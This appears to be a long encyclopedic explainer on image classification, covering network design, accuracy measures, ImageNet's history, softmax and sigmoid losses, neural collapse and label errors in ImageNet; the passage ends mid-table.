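# Image classification: how models assign images to a fixed list of classes, and how they fail

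## What an image classifier is and how it is built and tested

Image classification is the task of assigning an image to one class from a list fixed in advance. It is one of the older problems in computer vision, the branch of computing that deals with images, and programs for it sort photo collections, screen medical scans and check parts on assembly lines. Since about 2012, most of these programs have been neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings, or weights, are learned from example images rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers also use the task to study how neural networks fail, partly because it is easy to state and score.

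A computer represents a photograph as an array of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for image classification networks, has three values per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 150,528 in total. A classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns one class from a fixed list. If the list is dog, cat and golf cart, the network computes a score for each of the three, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability. It returns one of these three classes for any image it is given.

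Given a photograph of a dog sitting in a golf cart, the classifier returns either "dog" or "golf cart". The correct answer is the image's label, which is the class that the dataset's makers recorded for it. Related tasks handle the same photograph differently. Multi-label tagging gives a separate yes or no for each class, such as yes for dog, no for cat and yes for golf cart. Object detection adds positions by drawing a box around each object, so a second dog would get its own box. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to the dog and which to the cart. Captioning has no list of classes and produces a sentence such as "a dog sits in a golf cart".

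These tasks can share most of their machinery. *Integrated Recognition, Localization and Detection* (2013) describes OverFeat, a network from New York University that handled classification, localization (one box per class) and detection with one shared set of layers. In practice, the main difference between the tasks is often the effort of labeling. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) calculated that asking people about each of 200 classes in 60,000 images would take 80 times the effort of checking a single class in each of 150,000 images. For a dataset of a million photographs, one label per image was the practical limit.

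### Layers, units and features

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, and a unit holds one of these numbers. A feature is a property of the image that some part of the network responds to. For example, if a unit's number rises whenever the image contains a patch of fur, or a diagonal edge in one region, then the fur or the edge is a feature. Most image classifiers use one of two network designs.

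In a convolutional network most layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that made this design famous, has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep. Each filter moves in steps of four pixels and fills a 55-by-55 grid of units, one for each position. The network then replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer's filters run over these grids instead of over pixels, so their units can respond to combinations of the patterns the first layer detects, such as edges, and later layers can respond to combinations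 of those. Since the same filter covers the whole picture, a dog's ear produces much the same response on the left as on the right. AlexNet's last three layers are not arranged in grids. Every unit in them connects to every unit in the previous layer, and the final layer has one unit per class.

Google researchers introduced the vision transformer in 2020, basing its structure on language models. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches. The first layer converts the 768 pixel values of each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, each of which is a unit of the network) and adds a code for the patch's position. Each later layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, the layer computes weights for each patch that determine how much of every other patch's vector to mix into its own. A patch that shows the roof of a golf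 cart can thus receive information from a patch with a wheel at the far end of the picture in one step, where a convolutional network needs several layers to connect the two. In the second step, a small network transforms each patch's vector separately. After a dozen or more such layers, a single summary vector feeds the final layer, which again has one unit per class.

### Training images, test images and the two accuracy figures

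Builders divide their labelled images into three sets. The training procedure uses the training set to adjust the weights in small steps that lower a penalty called the loss. Builders use the validation set to make choices that this procedure does not settle, such as how many layers to use or when to stop. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to measure the finished model's accuracy. Accuracy on the training images would be a poor guide, because a network with tens of millions of weights can reproduce those images' labels and still do badly on others.

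Russakovsky and colleagues describe the yearly ImageNet contest, whose organisers kept the test labels secret from 2011 on. Contestants submitted their programs' outputs, and a server scored them. Researchers who publish outside the contest have mostly reported accuracy on the public validation images instead, so "ImageNet accuracy" in a paper usually means accuracy on images that the researchers could test against as often as they liked.

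Even a properly secret test set supports only a limited claim, which is that test accuracy predicts accuracy in use if the training images, the test images and the images later given to the classifier are all random draws from the same source. Shuffling one collection of photographs and then splitting it ensures this for the test set. ImageNet comes close to this. Its organisers took the training images from an existing collection, gathered more with the same search strategy, and divided the new ones at random into validation and test sets. But there is no guarantee that photographs given to the finished classifier a year later will be random draws from the same source.

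Accuracy itself comes in two common versions. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is anywhere among the five highest-scoring classes. Contest results usually appear as errors, which are one minus the accuracy. If image $i$ has label $C_i$ and the program returns the classes $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ in order of score, then over $N$ test images

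$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two classes agree and 1 if they differ. Top-1 error uses $c_{i1}$ alone. The organisers adopted the looser measure because of pictures like the dog in the golf cart. Their own example is an image with the label "strawberry" that also shows an apple: a program cannot tell which of the two the label names, and five attempts let it list both. They also tried a third measure, under which confusing two breeds of dog costs less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they kept only top-5. On a short list the measure is useless, of course. With three classes, top-5 accuracy is always 100 per cent.

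### Three lists: dog or cat, a thousand classes, golf cart or not

A useful list of classes needs at least two entries, such as dog and cat. In 2007, *Asirra*, by Elson, Douceur and colleagues, proposed telling cats from dogs as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let people into a website and keep automated programs out. Visitors had to pick out the cats in a set of 12 photographs, drawn from three million supplied by the pet-adoption site Petfinder.com. People solved it 99.6 per cent of the time in under 30 seconds, while random guessing would succeed once in 4,096 attempts.

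*Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) soon showed that a classifier could break the puzzle. Golle measured the colours and textures of the photographs and used the measurements to train support-vector machines, which separate two groups of points with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap. The classifier was right on 82.7 per cent of single images. At that accuracy, the probability of getting all 12 right is about 0.827 to the twelfth power, or one in ten, and Golle reported 10.3 per cent. By Golle's account, the earlier estimate for attacks of this kind was 0.2 per cent, which corresponds to an accuracy of only about 60 per cent per photograph. A success rate of one in ten is enough for an attacker, who can try as often as the website permits.

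ImageNet-1k, the standard dataset in research, is at the other end of the scale. It is the version of the ImageNet contest's dataset used from 2012 onwards. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with the validation and test images spread evenly over the classes. The classes range from abacus and golf cart to various kinds of wolf, and some subjects are divided much more finely than others. Russakovsky and colleagues included 120 breeds of dog to test fine distinctions, while domestic cats have five classes: tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian. There is no general "dog" or "cat" class because the organisers chose the list so that no class contains another, so a classifier with this list has to choose a narrower class. The photographs tend to be fairly close views. In the average class,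 the labelled object fills 35.8 per cent of the picture, against 24.1 per cent in PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest with 20 classes.

The builder of a yes/no golf-cart classifier has to decide which photographs will represent "no", because "no" covers everything a camera can record except golf carts. One option is to merge the other 999 classes of ImageNet-1k into a single "no" class. Golf carts would then make up only 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and a program that returned "no" for every picture would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" images avoids this problem, but the test set then no longer resembles ordinary photographs, in which golf carts are rare.

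### From hand-designed features to pretrained networks

Golle's attack belongs to the older way of building classifiers. A person decided which properties of an image to measure, a program computed them, and only the last step, the boundary between the classes, came from training. The early winners of the ImageNet contest worked on the same plan with far more elaborate measurements. Russakovsky and colleagues list the results:

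| Year | Winning entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features, support-vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | hand-designed features, support-vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |

The rows for 2010 and 2011 are only roughly comparable with the rest, since the organisers replaced 321 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The comparison within 2012 is cleaner. On the same images, the five other teams, all with hand-designed features, had errors between 26.2 and 34.5 per cent, and AlexNet stood ten points clear of the best of them. (Many accounts give its error as 15.3 per cent. That figure belongs to an entry with extra training data from a larger release of ImageNet.)

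Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It has eight layers with weights, about 650,000 units and 60 million weights. It learned its filters in training, including those that measure texture; nobody designed them by hand. Yann LeCun and others had already trained small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. Unlike them, Krizhevsky had a million labelled photographs and two graphics cards made for computer games, on which training took five to six days. Other teams soon switched to convolutional networks, which the vast majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. By 2017 the winning top-5 error was about 2.3 per cent, and the organisers ended the contest.

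Networks trained on ImageNet were also useful for other lists of classes, and a contest on the dog-and-cat problem was an early public demonstration. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis contests, opened it in September 2013 with 25,000 labelled Asirra photographs for training. Lopez (2013), in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*, reported that Golle's 82.7 per cent was the score to beat and that one entrant already had 96.7 per cent after two weeks. The next best score was 85.7 per cent, a gap wide enough to raise questions about the leader's methods. By the end of the contest a score of 96.7 per cent was unremarkable, and Pierre Sermanet, OverFeat's main author, won with 98.9 per cent, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). A program with that accuracy would solve the 12-image puzzle about 88 per cent of the time if its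 errors on different photographs were independent. People were still much more accurate. Their 99.6 per cent on whole puzzles works out at roughly one wrong photograph in 3,000, against one in 90 for the winning program.

Such scores required little training on cats and dogs themselves. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes the entry that came eighth of 215. Its builders downloaded OverFeat, already trained on ImageNet, ran each photograph through it, and kept the 4,096 numbers produced just before the layer that scores the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained small classifiers, most of them simple weighted sums, on these numbers and two similar sets of features, and each was right on 97 to 98 per cent of validation images. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition, with Deep Learning* describes how engineers later repeated the exercise on a rented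 machine. Extracting the features of 25,000 photographs took just under 23 minutes, and training the final classifier took 36 seconds. It was right on 98.89 per cent of the images they had held back, though these came from their own split of the data, not Kaggle's test set.

A pretrained model is a network that someone has trained on a large dataset and that others reuse. Starting from one is now the usual way to build a classifier for a new list of classes. A golf-cart detector for a single car park, for example, may need only a few hundred photographs of its own. The new classifier keeps the pretrained model's features unchanged, and it still assigns every image to a class on its list. FastML used a majority vote of nine models to classify photographs as cats or dogs. Four of the images with the most divided votes showed only the words "no photo available", but the vote still labelled each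 one a cat or a dog.

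## How a network turns pixels into one class

All the layers before the final one convert the pixel values $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h(x)$. The final layer computes one score per class from this vector, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. This is why the pictures that showed only the words "no photo available" were classified as cats or dogs. The 4,096 numbers that one team in the Kaggle contest took from OverFeat were a feature vector. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers often use as a baseline, produces a feature vector of 2,048 numbers.

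### Logits as sums of feature contributions

For each class $k$, the final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$, with one weight per feature, and a constant $b_k$. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. The result is the class's logit, or raw score:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j(x) + b_k.$$

In a ResNet-50 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, this layer has 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 constants.

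The logit is the sum of one contribution per feature, $w_{kj}h_j(x)$, plus the constant. Suppose a network has only three features, which respond to fur, a long muzzle and wheels, and that their values for a photograph of a dog beside a golf cart are 2, 1 and 1. With all constants at zero, the invented weights below give logits of 3 for dog, 1 for cat and -1 for golf cart.

| Class | Fur (value 2) | Long muzzle (value 1) | Wheels (value 1) | Logit |
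|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (-1) = -1 | 3 |
| cat | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × (-1) = -1 | 1 × (-1) = -1 | 1 |
| golf cart | 2 × (-1) = -2 | 1 × (-1) = -1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | -1 |

Fur adds 2 to the dog logit and 3 to the cat logit, so it favours "cat" over "dog". The wheels lower both logits by the same amount, so they don't affect the choice between the two. "Dog" beats "cat" here only because of the muzzle. A feature's contribution to one logit can therefore be misleading unless one compares it with the same feature's contribution to the rival class.

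Real networks have far too many features to read off this way, and most have no such tidy names. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues regroup the contributions. For each class, they find the combinations of contributions that vary most across its training images. The logit is then the sum of one term per combination, plus a constant that is the same for every image. This sum is still exact, and they used it to look for background objects that raise a class's logit. Neither the original sum nor the regrouped one divides the logit among the pixels. The layers that produce the "fur" value do more than take weighted sums, so that value can't be divided among the pixels as simply.

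### Probabilities, loss and gradient

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For logits of 3, 1 and -1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. The probabilities are 0.867 for dog, 0.117 for cat and 0.016 for golf cart. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so a program that only has to return a class could skip softmax and pick the largest logit. Training uses softmax because the penalty has to change smoothly as the weights change.

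The usual penalty is cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class $y$. Substituting the formula for softmax gives

$$L = -\log p_y = \log\Big(\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - z_y.$$

The first term does not depend on the label, and in the example it is 3.14. If the label is "dog", the loss is 3.14 - 3 = 0.14. For "cat" it is 2.14, and for "golf cart" 4.14.

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each logit rises. The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is exactly $p_k$. The second term contributes -1 for the labelled class and nothing for the others. If the target $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, then

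$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k.$$

| Label | Loss | Gradient, dog | Gradient, cat | Gradient, golf cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.14 | -0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| cat | 2.14 | 0.867 | -0.883 | 0.016 |
| golf cart | 4.14 | 0.867 | 0.117 | -0.984 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative entry means the logit goes up. The correction is small when the label is "dog", because the answer was already right, and large when the label is "golf cart". Nearly all of the larger correction goes into raising the golf-cart logit and lowering the dog logit. The entries in each row add up to zero because the probabilities and the targets each add up to one.

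Training can change the logits only by changing the weights. The gradient for the weight vector $w_k$ is $(p_k - t_k)\,h(x)$, so one training step on a dog photograph adds a small multiple of its feature vector to the dog weights and subtracts smaller multiples from the cat and golf-cart weights. With the features above, a step size of 0.1 and everything else held fixed, the logits move from 3, 1 and -1 to about 3.08, 0.93 and -1.01, and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.867 to 0.882.

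The same step also adjusts the earlier layers. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,w_k$, so the adjustment moves the image's features towards the dog weights and away from the weights of the other two classes. Over many steps, the features of dog images and the dog weights come to point in similar directions.

### Only differences count

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^{10}$, and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Logits of 13, 11 and 9 therefore give the same three probabilities as 3, 1 and -1, and so do -7, -9 and -11. An image that matches all three classes strongly can give the same output as one that matches them all badly, if the "dog" logit exceeds the other two by the same amounts in both cases.

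In *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, Li, Xiao and Shen (2025) trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Before training, they set the average of the constants $b_k$ to various values between 0 and 10. When they applied no separate pull towards zero, the constants ended up almost exactly where they had started. Training doesn't undo a shift shared by all ten constants because the shift does not change the loss.

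The probabilities of two classes depend only on the gap between their logits. Dog leads cat by 2, which makes it $e^2$, or 7.4, times as probable. Cat also leads golf cart by 2, so the ratio there is again 7.4. These ratios stay the same if somebody edits the list. Deleting "dog" from the final layer leaves cat and golf cart with logits of 1 and -1, and the same photograph of a dog becomes a "cat" with probability 0.88. It contains no more evidence of a cat than before; the 0.867 that had belonged to "dog" has simply gone to the remaining classes in proportion to what they had. Additions work in the same way. A fourth class, "wolf", with a logit of 3.5 would take 0.59 and leave "dog" with 0.36. (A network trained from the start on the changed list would also learn different features, so its numbers would differ.)

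With two classes, a single number is enough. The probability of "cat" in the shortened list is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^{-1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = \sigma(2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Applying the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the difference between two classes' logits therefore gives the same probability as softmax. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that subtracting one class's weight vector from the other's lets the network use one output instead of two. A yes/no golf-cart classifier usually has this form.

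### Every image falls in some class's region

The images that a network classifies as "dog" form the dog decision region. In terms of features, its boundaries are flat. The dog and cat logits are equal where $(w_{dog} - w_{cat}) \cdot h + b_{dog} - b_{cat} = 0$, which for the weights in the example reduces to

$$3 \times \text{muzzle} = 0.5 \times \text{fur}.$$

When the fur value is 2, the image is on the dog side of this boundary as long as the muzzle value exceeds one third. The wheel value does not affect which side the image is on. In pixel space, the same boundary is very irregular because the earlier layers bend and fold the space of images.

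Together the regions cover the whole space, because one of the three logits is always the largest, except in exact ties, which are rare enough for a program to break by any rule. If all three features are zero, the logits equal the constants, and the class with the largest constant is chosen. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image with 256 levels per value can take about $10^{362{,}500}$ forms. Nearly all of them look like static, and a dog/cat/golf-cart classifier assigns one of its three classes to each. The arithmetic builds in this closed-set assumption because softmax has no output for "none of these". That is one cause of high confidence on unfamiliar images, but there are others.

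### The labels contain no similarity between classes

Mistaking a dog for a cat is more forgivable than mistaking it for a golf cart, but standard cross-entropy loss does not distinguish between the two errors. The label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others, and the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, as *Competing Ratio Loss for Discriminative Multi-class Image Classification* (2019) also points out. If the label is "dog", probabilities of 0.867 for dog, 0.117 for cat and 0.016 for golf cart give a loss of 0.14. Swapping the cat and golf cart probabilities doesn't change the loss. Top-1 accuracy also ignores which wrong class the model chooses. The ImageNet organisers once tried a measure that gave a smaller penalty for confusing similar classes.

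Yet in the example the cat is 7.4 times as probable as the golf cart, and trained networks commonly confuse similar-looking classes. That similarity has to come from the images. Photographs of cats and dogs both show fur, legs and living rooms, and a layer that responds to fur in one will respond to it in the other, whatever the label. A dog photograph therefore raises the cat logit unless the network learns to lower it in response to some other feature, such as the muzzle. Renaming or reordering the classes would not change this. Because the similarity is visual, the labels do not lead the network to treat two different-looking classes as similar, even if people regard them as closely related.

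### Separate yes/no outputs

The main alternative to softmax applies a sigmoid to each logit separately. Each output is then the probability that the image belongs to one class, such as "dog", and the outputs need not add up to one. Logits of 3, 1 and -1 give 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, so both "dog" and "cat" are above 0.5. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of -7, -9 and -11 as for 3, 1 and -1, but the sigmoid outputs for -7, -9 and -11 are all below 0.001, so no class is accepted. *DOC* (2017), a system for classifying text, rejects an input if every output is below its threshold and otherwise returns the class with the highest output.

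Builders cannot simply put sigmoids on a network trained with softmax, because training with softmax leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined. They have to train with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which adds up one penalty per class:

$$L = -\log \sigma(z_y) - \sum_{k \neq y} \log\big(1 - \sigma(z_k)\big).$$

If the label is "dog", the example's loss is 0.05 for dog, 1.31 for cat and 0.31 for golf cart, or 1.68 in total (the terms are rounded). Softmax gave this image a small loss, but here the mistaken yes for "cat" adds most of the total. The gradient is again output minus target, $\sigma(z_k) - t_k$, but each class's gradient now depends only on its own logit, so raising the dog logit does not reduce the loss for "cat".

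A network with a separate sigmoid for each class can also give high scores to both "dog" and "golf cart" when a photograph shows a dog in a golf cart, which suits some modern training methods. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained a ResNet-50 partly on composite images, made by blending two photographs or pasting a piece of one into the other. Softmax requires the targets for the two classes to add up to 1, but with sigmoids both targets can be 1, which worked better. Their best network reached 80.4 per cent top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, compared with 75.2 to 79.5 per cent in earlier results for the same design. Most of that gain cannot be attributed to the loss, since they also changed the optimizer, the length of training and much else. When they used the best settings they found for each loss, binary cross-entropy, the loss used with sigmoids,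 was only slightly ahead.

Li and colleagues compared the two losses more directly. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet-1k and trained each for another 30 passes through the data, once with softmax and once with sigmoids. The sigmoid versions were more accurate by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Wightman and colleagues had repeated one of their own training runs with 100 random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so this difference is probably real, though small. The effect was much larger when Li and colleagues measured how well one threshold, the same for all images, separates the scores of correct classes from those of wrong classes. ResNet-50 scored 34.5 per cent with softmax and 66.9 per cent with sigmoids. One would expect this if softmax training only has to put each image's logits in the right order, without making them comparable across images.

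A network that can answer no may still fail to do so when it should. With ordinary logits, it answers yes to class $k$ wherever $w_k \cdot h + b_k > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This region extends without limit, as softmax regions do, and is closed only if all feature vectors have the same length. Li and colleagues' picture of it as a closed ball around the class's weight vector is therefore too favourable. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, obtained closed regions by replacing the weighted sum with minus the distance between $h$ and $w_k$, so that the output is 1 at the class's centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. On small images in 10 or 100 classes, their sigmoid networks matched the accuracy of softmax. But they found the distance-based version hard to train from scratch on datasets with as many classes as ImageNet.

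Softmax remains the more common choice when each image has one label. It focuses training on how the class scores compare, which determines the predicted class, and it is often easier to train. Wightman and colleagues, for example, had trouble getting binary cross-entropy to work with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest standard training procedure.

### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, since no finite logits give a probability of exactly one. Doubling the example's logits to 6, 2 and -2 leaves the answer at "dog" and still cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02. Training can therefore go on changing a network after it has stopped making errors on the training images, and builders often let it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last layer in this period. They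 found a pattern they called neural collapse, with four parts:

- The feature vectors of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. Every dog photograph in the training set ends up with nearly the same features.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
- Each class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
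- Choosing the largest logit becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

The equal spacing fixes the angles. If $C$ vectors of length one add up to zero and the angle between any two is $\theta$, the squared length of their sum, $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$, is also zero, so $\cos\theta = -1/(C-1)$. For dog, cat and golf cart, the angle is 120 degrees and the means form an equilateral triangle. For 1,000 classes, it is just over 90 degrees. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. The last part of the pattern follows from the others. The squared distance from $h$ to a mean $\mu_k$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_k + \|\mu_k\|^2$, so if all the means are equally long, the nearest mean has the largest product $h \cdot \mu_k$. Since the weights point along the means, its class also has the largest logit.

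In a fully collapsed network, the class means no longer reflect the visual similarity between cats and dogs. The dog mean is exactly as far from the cat mean as from the golf-cart mean. A training photograph of a dog could no longer have the logits 3, 1 and -1, because the two wrong classes would have to tie, as in 3, -1.5 and -1.5. Li and colleagues observed this in their ten-class digit networks. Without the constants, the labelled class's score settled near 5.64 and each of the other nine near -0.63, which is minus one ninth of 5.64.

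Papyan and colleagues found this pattern across three types of convolutional network and seven datasets, from MNIST to a reduced version of ImageNet with 600 images per class. They trained 480 networks in total, each for 300 to 350 passes through the data. For each of the 21 combinations of network type and dataset, they tracked the spread within classes, the lengths and angles of the class means, and the match between the means and the weights. All of these measures moved towards the collapsed state, and continued to do so after the training errors had almost disappeared.

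A simplified mathematical model suggests why collapse occurs. The model ignores the earlier layers, lets the feature vectors take any value, and penalizes large features and weights. If every class has the same number of examples and there are at least $C-1$ features, the loss is lowest exactly at the collapsed arrangement. Li and colleagues proved the same for binary cross-entropy, so the result does not depend on softmax. However, the proofs only describe the minimum of the loss, and a real network may finish training well above it.

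Papyan and colleagues also argued that collapse brings benefits, including better accuracy on new images. Between the point where training errors vanished and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet it fell for two of the three networks, from 65.4 to 64.5 per cent for the ResNet and from 65.0 to 62.4 for the DenseNet. Their method also made a gain more likely to appear, because for each combination they reported the learning rate that gave the best test result at the end of training.

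Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguished collapse on training images from collapse on test images. Across five datasets, they found collapse on training images in most cases but never on test images. The features of new dog photographs remain spread out around the dog mean. When they trained a network on more images, the spread shrank on test images but grew on training images, so stronger collapse in training went with worse results on new images. They concluded that collapse mainly describes how a network fits its training data.

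Collapse can also make a network less suitable for reuse. Hui and colleagues relabelled photographs of eight kinds of object and animal as just "object" or "animal", trained a network on these two classes, saved it at several stages, and then retrained each saved version to distinguish all eight. Versions that had collapsed more were less accurate after retraining. In the extreme case, if ten equally common classes have collapsed onto two points, with five classes at each, a classifier that uses those features can be right at most 20 per cent of the time. Other researchers have linked collapse to better transfer to new classes, and the disagreement may be due to how finely the original list of classes divides the images.

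Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out about 3,900 training runs for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* and concluded that whether collapse happens at all depends on the training procedure. Full collapse requires the class weight vectors to sum to zero, because equally spaced vectors cancel out. Under stochastic gradient descent, the loss never changes this sum, because its gradients with respect to those vectors add up to zero. Only weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, shrinks the sum.

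Adam and AdamW, two other common training procedures, rescale the gradient separately for each weight. In a simplified version that keeps only the signs, the dog row of the example becomes -1, 1 and 1, which adds up to 1, so the loss pushes the sum away from zero. Adam includes weight decay in the gradient before rescaling it, and the decay can eventually reverse the signs. AdamW applies decay separately, after the rescaling, and Zhao and colleagues proved for the simplified version that the sum then settles at a value other than zero. Consistent with this, networks trained with Adam in their experiments often collapsed, while those trained with AdamW failed to show at least one part of the pattern. In some AdamW runs the features gathered tightly around evenly spaced means, but the weights did not line up with them. Choosing the nearest mean matched the network's answers whenever training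 accuracy approached 100 per cent, whether or not the network collapsed, so that part of the pattern is weak evidence for the rest.

Li and colleagues had reported that all their measures of collapse approached zero under AdamW too. They added their penalty on large features and weights to the loss itself, which resembles Adam's form of decay and may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the usual measures can level off at small values that look like collapse. They mostly tested small networks on small images, and their results for vision transformers, which are commonly trained with AdamW, are only preliminary. In one series of runs on handwritten digits, they moved from AdamW to Adam in steps while keeping the total decay constant. Collapse grew steadily stronger, but accuracy on the validation images hardly changed.

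## Where the list of classes and the labels come from

A network learns from the labels and is scored against them, even when they are wrong. For ImageNet-1k, the organisers started with nouns as the classes, searched the web for each one, and paid people to confirm that the photographs matched.

### From a noun to a labelled photograph

The nouns come from WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University. WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets, gives each synset a short definition, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog", for example. The full ImageNet has photographs for 21,841 synsets. For the first contest, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers drew classes from these at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. They later dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", because the contest had begun to require a box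 around each object and it is hard to draw one around a beach.

ImageNet's builders found photographs by entering each synset's synonyms into several image search engines. Each search returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures. To get more, they added words from broader synsets ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the results. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. The organisers encouraged workers to accept images even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. At least ten people voted on a first sample from each class, and how much they agreed determined how many votes the remaining images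 needed. For example, images for the class "Burmese cat" might need five votes each, while images for the broader class "cat" would need far fewer.

Workers confirmed a proposed label for each image and never chose among the 1,000 classes. A photograph of a whippet in a golf cart could be labeled "whippet" or "golf cart", depending on which search found it, and workers could truthfully confirm either. The label therefore often reflects the search query, which may not name the object a viewer would notice first.

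In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, always with a different label. ImageNet's organisers seem to have removed copies only within a class, so a picture returned by searches for two classes could stay in the dataset under both labels. A network that has learned the training label will usually get the validation copy wrong. When Kisel and colleagues left these images out, the top-1 accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, rose from 85.6 to 86.5 per cent.

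An ambiguous query can also return images of the wrong thing. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains tigers and small South American wild cats that share the name. Kisel and colleagues ran the training images of this class through OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It assigned 57.2 per cent of them to "tabby", 23.8 per cent to "tiger" and 6.9 per cent to "tiger cat". OpenCLIP makes errors, but it classified none of the images labelled "tabby" as tigers, so plausibly about a quarter of the images in the "tiger cat" class show tigers. The "canoe" class has a different problem. Most of its training images show canoes, but all its validation images show kayaks, which have no class of their own.

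The organisers checked 1,500 of the test images and found five errors, which makes 99.7 per cent of the labels correct. But they asked the same question as the workers, whether the image contains something that fits the label, and checkers without special knowledge can easily miss mistakes made by workers who also lack it. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to examine four classes from the weasel family. The expert found that the label was right for 68 per cent of the validation images of minks, 44 per cent of weasels and 32 per cent of polecats. Only one of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and most of the others showed pets. Wild animals make up more than a quarter of ImageNet-1k, yet its makers consulted no wildlife experts, as Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) point out in *Bugs in the Data*. Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists and judged 11.5 per cent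 of the 269 wild-animal classes to be unclear and 11.9 per cent to overlap with others.

### When one label does not fit

One picture in the "computer mouse" class also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. A rule such as "label the most prominent object" would not settle which label to use, because people disagree about what is prominent.

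Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had to set rules for such cases when they relabelled all 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Their new labels, ReImageNet, allow any number of classes per image and attach each class to a box around the object. Some objects also have attributes, such as "rendition" for toys and drawings.

| Case | Example | What ReImageNet records |
|---|---|---|
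| Several objects | a barbershop with clocks and a vase | every class that stands out |
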